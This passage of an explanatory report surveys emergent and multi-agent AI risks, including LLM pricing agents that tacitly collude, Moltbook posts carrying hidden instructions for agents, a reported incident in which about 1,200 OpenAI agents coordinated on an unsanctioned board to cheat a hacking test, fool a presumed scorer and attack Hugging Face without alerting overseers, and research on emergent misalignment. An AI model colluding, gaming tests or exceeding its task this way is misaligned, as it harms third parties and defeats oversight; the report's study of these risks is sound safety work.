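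All three models are now old, but the result still counts against a general rule that selection makes AI agents selfish. But Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral group, and they acknowledge that the changes might come from the way new agents wrote their strategies. The game also concerned generosity between AI agents, while Hendrycks worries about how they will treat people. Agents could cooperate well with one another and still harm humans.

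Batu El and James Zou (2025) found that models trained to compete for an audience's approval became more likely to behave harmfully. This supports the warning from Müller and colleagues that platforms which select for engagement may undo a developer's earlier safety work. The finding is weaker evidence about natural selection, because El and Zou trained the models rather than letting variants reproduce at different rates. A company could cause the same harm through ordinary training.

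## Can many AI agents cause harm that none of them would cause alone?

Even if selection doesn't change which agents a population contains, the population can do harm if agents that behave well separately behave badly together. This idea comes from the study of complex systems, which consist of many parts that respond to one another, such as cities, financial markets and ant colonies. Some safety researchers regard groups of AI agents as complex systems. If they are right, testing each agent by itself cannot show that the group is safe. Groups of language models already work in finance, defence and energy, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026).

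### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The argument goes back to research on industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies, such as nuclear power stations, will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned, so several minor faults can combine into a failure that the operators do not recognise. The systems are also "tightly coupled", meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow warned that extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

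AI agents pose an added problem because, unlike a valve in a power station, they change their behaviour in response to other agents, users and overseers. Drivers do the same when a city builds a motorway, and the traffic it attracts may leave the roads as crowded as before. When AI agents respond to each other, the resulting feedback can magnify a small change or cancel out a deliberate correction.

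Suppose two online shops sell the same book, and each has an agent that sets its price once a day. The first shop wants to be slightly cheaper, so its agent charges 1% less than the second shop. The second has better reviews, so its agent charges 10% more than the first. Each rule is sensible and passes a test against a competitor that always charges $10, with the first agent charging $9.90 and the second $11. But when the agents face each other, the second shop's price grows every day by a factor of 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089. A $10 book costs about $23 after ten days and $710 after fifty. If the second agent charged only 0.5% more than the first, the factor would be about 0.995 and the price would slowly fall.

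Testing either agent against a fixed price would not reveal this fault. But anyone who knew both rules could predict it with one multiplication, and a price cap would prevent it. The example is a reason to test agents together, but it does not show that groups are beyond control. Language models are harder to analyse because nobody can write down the rule they follow.

There are also two objections to the general claim that complex systems are hard to control. The claim risks being circular if "complex" partly means "hard to understand". The usual examples also describe a single failed intervention, but people can learn from a failure and try again. If a new motorway fills with traffic, a city can try a toll next, and officials can use drivers' response to the motorway to plan it better. This second objection is a good one where people have time for several attempts, but it is weaker if the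 first failure is irreversible or the agents act faster than people can respond.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, groups these failures by how the agents' goals relate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to act together, like two robots in a corridor that each keep waiting for the other to pass. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and their rivalry does damage. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve.

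*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a price war in which firms run by language models undercut one another until their prices fall below their costs and a wave of bankruptcies destroys the market. The price war went faster when the firms could see more of their competitors' prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents that could message each other raised their prices step by step instead. One would try a higher price and the others would follow, although nobody had told them to cooperate. In a second experiment, agents agreed from the start to fix prices.

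These failures can require opposite remedies. A messaging channel would help the robots in the corridor, but one gave the pricing agents a way to collude. The categories also leave some cases out. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* reports groups whose members conform to one another or defer to an agent with authority, which can happen whatever the agents' goals are. It calls such failures irreducible to individual agents. This is true if it means that studying one agent alone would not reveal them, but they may still follow from the agents and their connections, as weak emergence requires.

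### An experiment on prices

High prices are a useful test case because a single seller usually cannot sustain them. A shop that charges too much loses customers to its competitors, unless they charge too much as well. Sellers may keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion, if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier pricing algorithms learned to do this, but often only after long training. Language models can do it within a few dozen rounds of setting prices.

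Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put small, cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in charge of simulated firms. Four firms compete in each market. Every round, firm $i$ sets a price $p_i$ and sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

units, which cost it 1 each, so that its profit is $(p_i-1)q_i$. The formula makes customers move to cheaper sellers, and some of them buy nothing when every price is high.

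If each firm sets its best price given what the others currently charge, all four charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they acted together as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. By the same formula, a firm that charged 2.05 while the others stayed at 1.33 would earn only about 0.02, and a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. A high price therefore lasts only if none of the four firms undercuts it.

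The instructions told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination or undercutting. Agents could not communicate. Each saw the prices from the last 20 rounds and a short note that it had written to itself. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured collusion by

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the firms' average profit, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means that firms earn no more than under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopoly.

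Markets with four Claude agents reached 0.79, those with four Gemini agents 0.72 and those with four DeepSeek agents 0.24. Firms in the GPT markets captured none of the extra profit, but customers were no better off. Prices there drifted above even the monopoly level, and the firms lost too many sales.

Lee found no significant overall difference in collusion between markets with mixed models and markets with a single model. Mixing models might be expected to reduce collusion, since agents find it easier to anticipate copies of themselves, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies how two sellers that rely on the same model can come to collude. But only the market with one firm for each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents were enough to stop any market from settling. Gemini tended to lead prices upwards, but in mixed markets Claude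 and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more. A regulator looking only for the firm that raised prices would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

The way a company uses a model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they set one price per round and saw the full record of competitors' prices. They avoid calling this "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning. Agents that received only summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to use over many rounds, moved towards competitive prices. In *Agent Bazaar*, information about competitors' prices fuelled a price war instead of keeping prices high. The same design choice can therefore cause different harms in different markets, so companies would have to test the model, its setup and the market together.

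All of these markets were simulated, and Lee used cheap models with reasoning turned down or off. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that little public data exists because companies have only recently begun using language models to set prices. The closest real-world evidence, which Lee cites, is a study of older pricing software by Assad and colleagues (2024). They found that profit margins on petrol in Germany rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but instructions not to collude did not.

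### Could general intelligence arise in a group?

A group of agents might also have abilities that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. It compares such a group to a company, which can do things that no employee could do alone. Market prices similarly reflect more information than any one trader has.

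If this happened, developers who tested models one at a time could miss when a dangerous ability appeared. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adds that rigorous safety certification could make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents might lose business to less regulated ones.

Companies also show how much can go wrong when many agents divide up a task. If ten agents each complete their step correctly 90% of the time, and every step has to succeed, the group succeeds only about 35% of the time. Better checking would raise this figure, but someone has to design and pay for the checks. An operator may also be able to disable a patchwork by cutting the connections between its agents, a weakness that a single powerful model lacks.

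### Moltbook

Moltbook, a website that opened in January 2026, looked like a chance to see what AI agents would do together outside a laboratory. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that it has more than two million registered agents. Some observers saw it as a "liftoff" moment for AI, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026).

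The network of agents on Moltbook has some features of human social networks, such as short chains of contacts between members. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* suggests that the agents may be imitating human behaviour online only superficially, without sustained exchanges. Attention was also extremely unequal, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

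It is also hard to tell what the agents did by themselves. Their owners write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as more like programmable personas than independent actors. Some people also got past the check meant to keep humans out, then posted spam and hidden instructions for agents.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate human influence from independent activity. An agent running by itself posts on a regular schedule, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. About 37% of authors posted irregularly. When the site reopened after a 44-hour shutdown, they made up 88% of those who posted in the first six hours, which fits with people being at hand to reconnect them. The content of posts didn't distinguish the two groups. Regular timing doesn't prove independence,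 though, since an agent on a schedule still follows the file that its owner wrote.

An alarming conversation on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents develop dangerous aims together. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) still considers the site valuable for studying large-scale interaction, but warns that public records do not show how much people were steering it.

### The Hugging Face incident

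An incident that began inside OpenAI is much better documented. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

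OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of these agents started a message board in a shared system that the agents used to install software. More than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

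At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Some that had the same task formed teams, and larger projects soon followed. The founder of the board passed its research to an agent with the same task and a bigger budget, and that agent became the main coordinator. While the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Recipients often delegated parts of these assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had worked on something that originated with the coordinator. Agents used terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

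Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They hesitated to use this method because they believed an automated scorer would read their work records and reject flags obtained by cheating. Much of what they did next was aimed at understanding and fooling the scorer, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The founder of the board had passed the belief on to the coordinator as fact, and hundreds of agents then worked on getting past the check.

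Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote that hacking a real company was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, readers pointed out that some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to trick people into helping.

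The attack lost momentum on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. It had also revealed little that would help the agents fool the scorer. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, but OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems after that date.

### One bad test, shared training or emergence?

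A simple explanation is that OpenAI gave the same flawed test to many copies of a model. Nearly all the agents involved had ExploitGym tasks, and one LessWrong commenter, citing METR's report, says 30–40% of these tasks were impossible. The commenter argues that the test was an important cause and that developers should stop using it. Another reader suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communication and concealment were useful for this.

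Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes behaviour that is harder to explain this way. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she reports that agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own tasks. Some of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose by helping, but an interest in their own scores gave them no reason to do it.

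Shared training could explain why the agents cooperated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names. Copies of one model are likely to find the same arguments persuasive. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If cooperating on those boards helped them earn rewards, training may have taught them to seek out and help one another. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a hypothesis.

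Even if both explanations are right, the group still mattered. Some agents ended their own runs to produce information that others then used, which a lone agent could not have done. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-running one, probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones. This gives some support to the patchwork hypothesis, although the agents never achieved their main goal, and METR says coordination may sometimes have distracted them. Seeing others take part also seems to have encouraged agents to keep going, since they cited their peers as a reason to continue.

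The flawed test probably explains why so many agents were inclined to cheat, and interaction between them explains how their cheating grew into an attack on another company. It is less clear how much their shared training contributed. OpenAI could find out by repeating the test with only solvable tasks, with a mixture of models, or without letting the agents communicate. Others could not easily do this, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.

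The evidence has other limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions were disclosed. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and in one case the AI analysis understated an agent's deception. The overseers struggled to keep up, as the argument from novelty predicts, although the amount of activity was as much a cause as its originality.

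Cotra considers the incident far more severe than earlier ones. She thinks agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. But the July agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. Future agents would need different aims as well as greater ability for Cotra's scenario to happen.

### Does complexity science offer methods or only words?

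Groups of agents could be dangerous in new ways without complexity science being the right way to study them. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a LessWrong dialogue, habryka and Nora_Ammann disagree about the field's value. Habryka suspects that this kind of thinking is "usually a trap". Several times he has spent a long time on such work and concluded that it had very little content. He thinks a field makes progress when its members share a method for settling disputes, as mathematicians do with proofs, and he asks what complexity science's method is and what it has achieved.

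Ammann agrees that some of the work is hollow, and she defends the field's tools rather than the field as a whole. These tools include network science, the mathematics of systems that change over time, and control theory. Researchers can use them in biology, economics or AI, and check the results against data as in any other science. Her main example is complexity economics, which drops the assumptions that people are perfectly rational and markets are always in balance. She believes this has helped economists model financial crises, though she says she would need to check exactly what they have shown.

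Habryka looked up another example during the conversation, an index that predicts a country's economic growth from the complexity of its economy. He expected it to be bogus, found no convincing criticism, and became somewhat more favourable. Ammann admitted that the field has fewer visible successes than she would have expected, and lowered her opinion of it a little. She suggested that successful ideas may get absorbed into ordinary science and lose the label. If so, the field's record is hard to judge, because other disciplines get the credit for its successes but not the blame for its failures.

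Models of epidemics divide a population into individuals and contacts, and they work well. As critics have pointed out, defenders therefore overstate the case when they say, as they sometimes do, that complex systems cannot be understood by breaking them into parts. Similar models could also help with AI. Suppose an agent that reads a malicious instruction passes it on to 1.2 other agents on average, so the instruction spreads. If the operator removes a fifth of the connections between agents, the average falls to 0.96 and the spread dies out, although no individual agent has become safer. Someone who studied agents one at a time would be unlikely to think of this safeguard.

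Until recently, researchers who simulated societies had to give their agents a few simple rules. They can now use language models as agents, which makes richer experiments possible and may give the older tools of complexity science more to analyze. But so far, the best evidence about groups of AI agents draws little on complexity science. Lee used a market model from economics, and METR's investigators read transcripts. Complexity science would deserve more attention if researchers used it to make a successful prediction, such as how many unstable agents it takes to unsettle a market of a given size.

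## Do new abilities appear unpredictably in single models?

A single AI model can surprise its developers without interacting with any other agent. Developers usually train small models before large ones, partly because the small ones are cheap and give some idea of what the large one will do. But if a dangerous ability, such as writing working attack software, appears only in the large model, tests on the small ones will have given little protection. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an ability that appears suddenly is much harder to contain than one that develops predictably, because it is hard to prepare safeguards in advance. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether abilities appear this way.

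### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that only larger models have. One is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion.

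In another test, a model had to judge how a word was used in context. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its design was at fault and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without that change. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what it would take to overcome a failure they already knew about.

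The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Better training data may be the reason. A rule that required safety tests only above a certain size could therefore miss a smaller model with better training.

Wei and colleagues also warned that risks such as unintended deception might emerge, but they had little evidence of this. The harms they surveyed followed no single pattern as models grew. For example, larger GPT-3 models did worse on a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, but the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models did much better than chance on a multiple-choice version of that test.

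### Does the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, an answer has $L$ tokens, and the mistakes are independent. If the answer counts only when every token is right, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^L.$$

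For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually get none right, so a researcher might conclude that it had no ability.

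Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The sudden improvement disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately made an image classifier that improved gradually seem to gain its ability suddenly, by giving credit only when it classified several images correctly in a row.

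Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps on several tasks vanished when they rescored the same outputs by the probability the model had given to each option.

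Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best part of the explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are artefacts, and say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### When only complete success does harm

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under an all-or-nothing score and gradual under a finer one. For safety, it matters more which score tracks the harm. If a break-in takes ten steps and fails unless all of them work, the relevant score is the all-or-nothing one in the last column of the table. When a model improves from 80% to 95% on each step, its mistakes fall smoothly, but its chance of completing the break-in rises from about 11% to about 60%.

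The smooth measure can still provide a warning, since it shows progress even before a model has completed a whole task. But using it to forecast success on long tasks requires great precision. Suppose a developer expects the next model to complete each step of a 50-step task with probability 0.93, and the true figure is 0.97. The developer would predict success about 3% of the time, but the model would succeed about 22% of the time.

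All-or-nothing scores can also make a model look safer than it is. An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds 11% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 69% chance of at least one success. A test of a dangerous ability should therefore allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

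Some jumps remain when tests are scored more finely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token in ordinary text. On two large multiple-choice tests, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model gave to the right answer.

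Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation neither side had proposed. They trained small models on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At each model size, they trained hundreds of models that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer additions and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a sudden jump in ability.

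The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured errors on a continuous scale, so scoring alone does not explain the split. One change was abrupt, however, since no model below a minimum size succeeded and a few just above it succeeded completely.

They found a similar pattern in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers at random 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, only some copies learned to answer in the required format. Copies of a model three times as large learned to do so consistently. Answering in the right format is a modest skill, and nobody can afford to repeat the experiment by training dozens of frontier models. But if dangerous abilities emerge this way, small trial runs could easily miss them. If 30% of runs at a given size produce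 an ability, a developer who tries three runs will miss it about a third of the time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models, using tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned that task, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models generally learned it earlier. Within a run, the ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to.

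The researchers then copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, and that version gained most of the missing ability. So a model that fails a test completely may need only a small internal change to pass it. These models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether complicated abilities depend on so few parts.

### Can developers forecast a jump?

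*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them (39%). Some of the others jumped suddenly, but on some, larger models did worse, and on others the results were too noisy to show a trend. The pattern also depended on experimental details. Performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices.

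*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that benchmark accuracy can be predicted from the amount of computation used in training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to make such forecasts. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But a method with a low average error can still be far off on one task, and that may be the only task a safety team cares about.

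The hardest case is a task on which every small model scores near zero, because there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models part of a worked solution. Even weak models then solve some problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fit a single curve to all the results. Leaving out its upper and lower limits, it is

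$$\text{accuracy}=\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, $H$ is the share of the solution revealed, and the $\beta$s are numbers estimated from the data. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

As an invented example, suppose $\beta_1=2$, $\beta_2=4$ and $\beta_3=-6$, and measure $C$ so that it is 0 for a small model and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in computation. The small model solves about 0.2% of problems without hints and about 12% when given the whole solution. A model with 100 times the computation would also solve about 12%, but without hints. Researchers can therefore use hints to see in a small model a trend that would otherwise appear only in much larger ones.

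Across three sets of mathematics and general-knowledge problems, this method reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the researchers used only the two smallest models in a family to predict the score of the largest, which was 12%. The standard method predicted nearly 100%, while their method was off by 3 percentage points.

There are several obstacles to using the method for safety. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried it on dangerous abilities, and the method needs worked solutions, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. One series of forecasts was also less accurate with single runs. The average error was 10.2 points when they relied on the original single runs and 3.3 when they trained several models at most sizes, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that luck matters. Those forecasts also used a stronger model to guide the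 weaker ones, and the developer of the world's most capable model may not have a stronger one.

Another approach is to look for warning signs during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) again studies the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on a component that attends to the previous token. In 30 small models, this component typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, a lead of about 15% of training. A rule based on this lead predicted when the ability would appear to within 150 steps in 19 of 20 new runs.

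Howe then made the component useful for another purpose and trained ten models that could not acquire the ability. The component formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. The models had only two layers, and earlier researchers had already worked out which component to watch. Nobody knows which components to watch for most dangerous abilities.

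All these methods also require someone to name the ability in advance. Wei and colleagues think we probably don't know everything a large language model can do. Better forecasts would therefore help with dangers developers have already thought of, such as hacking, but much less with others.

### Steady averages and sudden results

Overall progress in AI looks much more regular than progress on single tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. An earlier analysis put the rise at about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. Anyone who extended the old trend in April 2024 would have expected about half the progress that followed, so even this average was hard to forecast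 at that point.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was far more abrupt. In this benchmark, an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

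ARC Prize's *Results* lists still higher scores for November, including 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These may come from a different harness, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Inkling 2 Small, another November model, scored only 2.6%, although it nearly matched GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series (96.5% against 98.5%). The ARC-AGI-1 scores alone would have given little reason to expect so large a gap on the newer test.

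Part of a jump can also come from the harness, the software that runs the model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping that reasoning and summarising older material. A safety test with a poor harness could miss an ability that users later unlock without changing the model.

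An average can rise steadily even when individual results jump suddenly. If a different one of ten tests goes from 0% to 100% each month, the average rises by 10 points a month. Epoch AI's index is more complicated than a simple average, but it has a similar limitation. It may show roughly how capable the next models will be overall without showing whether they will be able to design a pathogen.

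### Emergent misalignment

A model's behavior can change unexpectedly, as well as its abilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes further training risky, because a developer who tests a model only on the subject of its new training data may miss the damage.

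Later work partly explains the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but stronger for some questions than others. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which suggests that developers could predict some of the damage. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. This may be why training on one subject changes answers about others.

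The effect may also be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it, but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely a result of differences in the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. Experiments of this kind need a comparison in which the harmful and harmless examples match in length and style.

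*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training the model on good behaviour afterwards, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. All three reduced misalignment on standard tests, but it could remain hidden and return when a prompt resembled the harmful data. For example, a model trained on insecure code might answer ordinary questions well but give malicious answers to questions formatted like programming tasks. Testers therefore need to include prompts that resemble any unsafe material in the training data.

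### How this differs from open-ended growth

Emergent abilities and emergent misalignment both show that earlier observations can be a poor guide to what comes next, which is also the central worry about open-ended systems. But both arise during training. Afterward, the model can keep writing new text indefinitely, but it does not keep gaining abilities or becoming more misaligned unless someone retrains it, gives it better tools or lets it accumulate memories.

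This lets developers hold back a finished model for months while they test it and then release the same model they tested, which they could not do with a system that keeps changing. They may still miss something, as the harness results and the hidden misalignment show.

A company that trains a series of models comes closer to an open-ended process, with each model as a new artifact. How surprising the series looks depends on the observer. Someone who followed only Epoch AI's index since late 2024 would have seen few surprises, while someone who followed ARC-AGI-3 would have seen several. But the company can stop after any model and decide whether to train another, whereas a self-modifying agent can go straight from one change to the next unless its operators build in a pause.

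## What does this concern add to established AI safety topics?

Safety researchers can explain many of the failures described so far without mentioning open-ended growth. The concern adds something only if it helps them predict what their existing explanations do not, or find a safeguard they would otherwise miss.

### Six established topics

An objective is misspecified if it rewards something other than what the developer wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants were visible. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that works in training but not in new situations. Thorstad describes another agent that had learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

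Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people may slowly and irreversibly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in these areas.

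The tests in the last column of this table are suggestions, not established methods.

| Topic | What it already explains | What open-ended growth would add | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objectives | An agent does what earns the reward instead of what its developer wanted | There may be no objective to correct, or it may change again after someone corrects it | Correct the objective and keep the system running. If the harm never returns, misspecification explains it |
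| Misgeneralised goals | An agent pursues the wrong goal in a situation that training did not cover | The agent's goals keep changing after training | Put a frozen early copy in the same situation. If it misbehaves too, drift is not needed to explain the failure |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with many different goals may seek power or resist shutdown | Systems without lasting goals may do the same if the most persistent ones get copied | Vary the goals without copying any agents, then vary the copying without giving agents lasting goals |
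| Recursive self-improvement | Capability may grow faster and faster | The standard of improvement may itself change | Score early and late versions by both the original and the current standard |
| Oversight of more capable systems | People cannot judge work that they do not understand | Overseers' knowledge goes out of date, even if the system becomes no more capable | Pause the system. If its overseers catch up, the problem was its pace |
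| Gradual loss of human influence | People lose influence because AI does what they used to do | Influence may keep falling because AI keeps changing faster than people adapt | Compare industries that use unchanging AI systems with similar ones whose systems keep changing |

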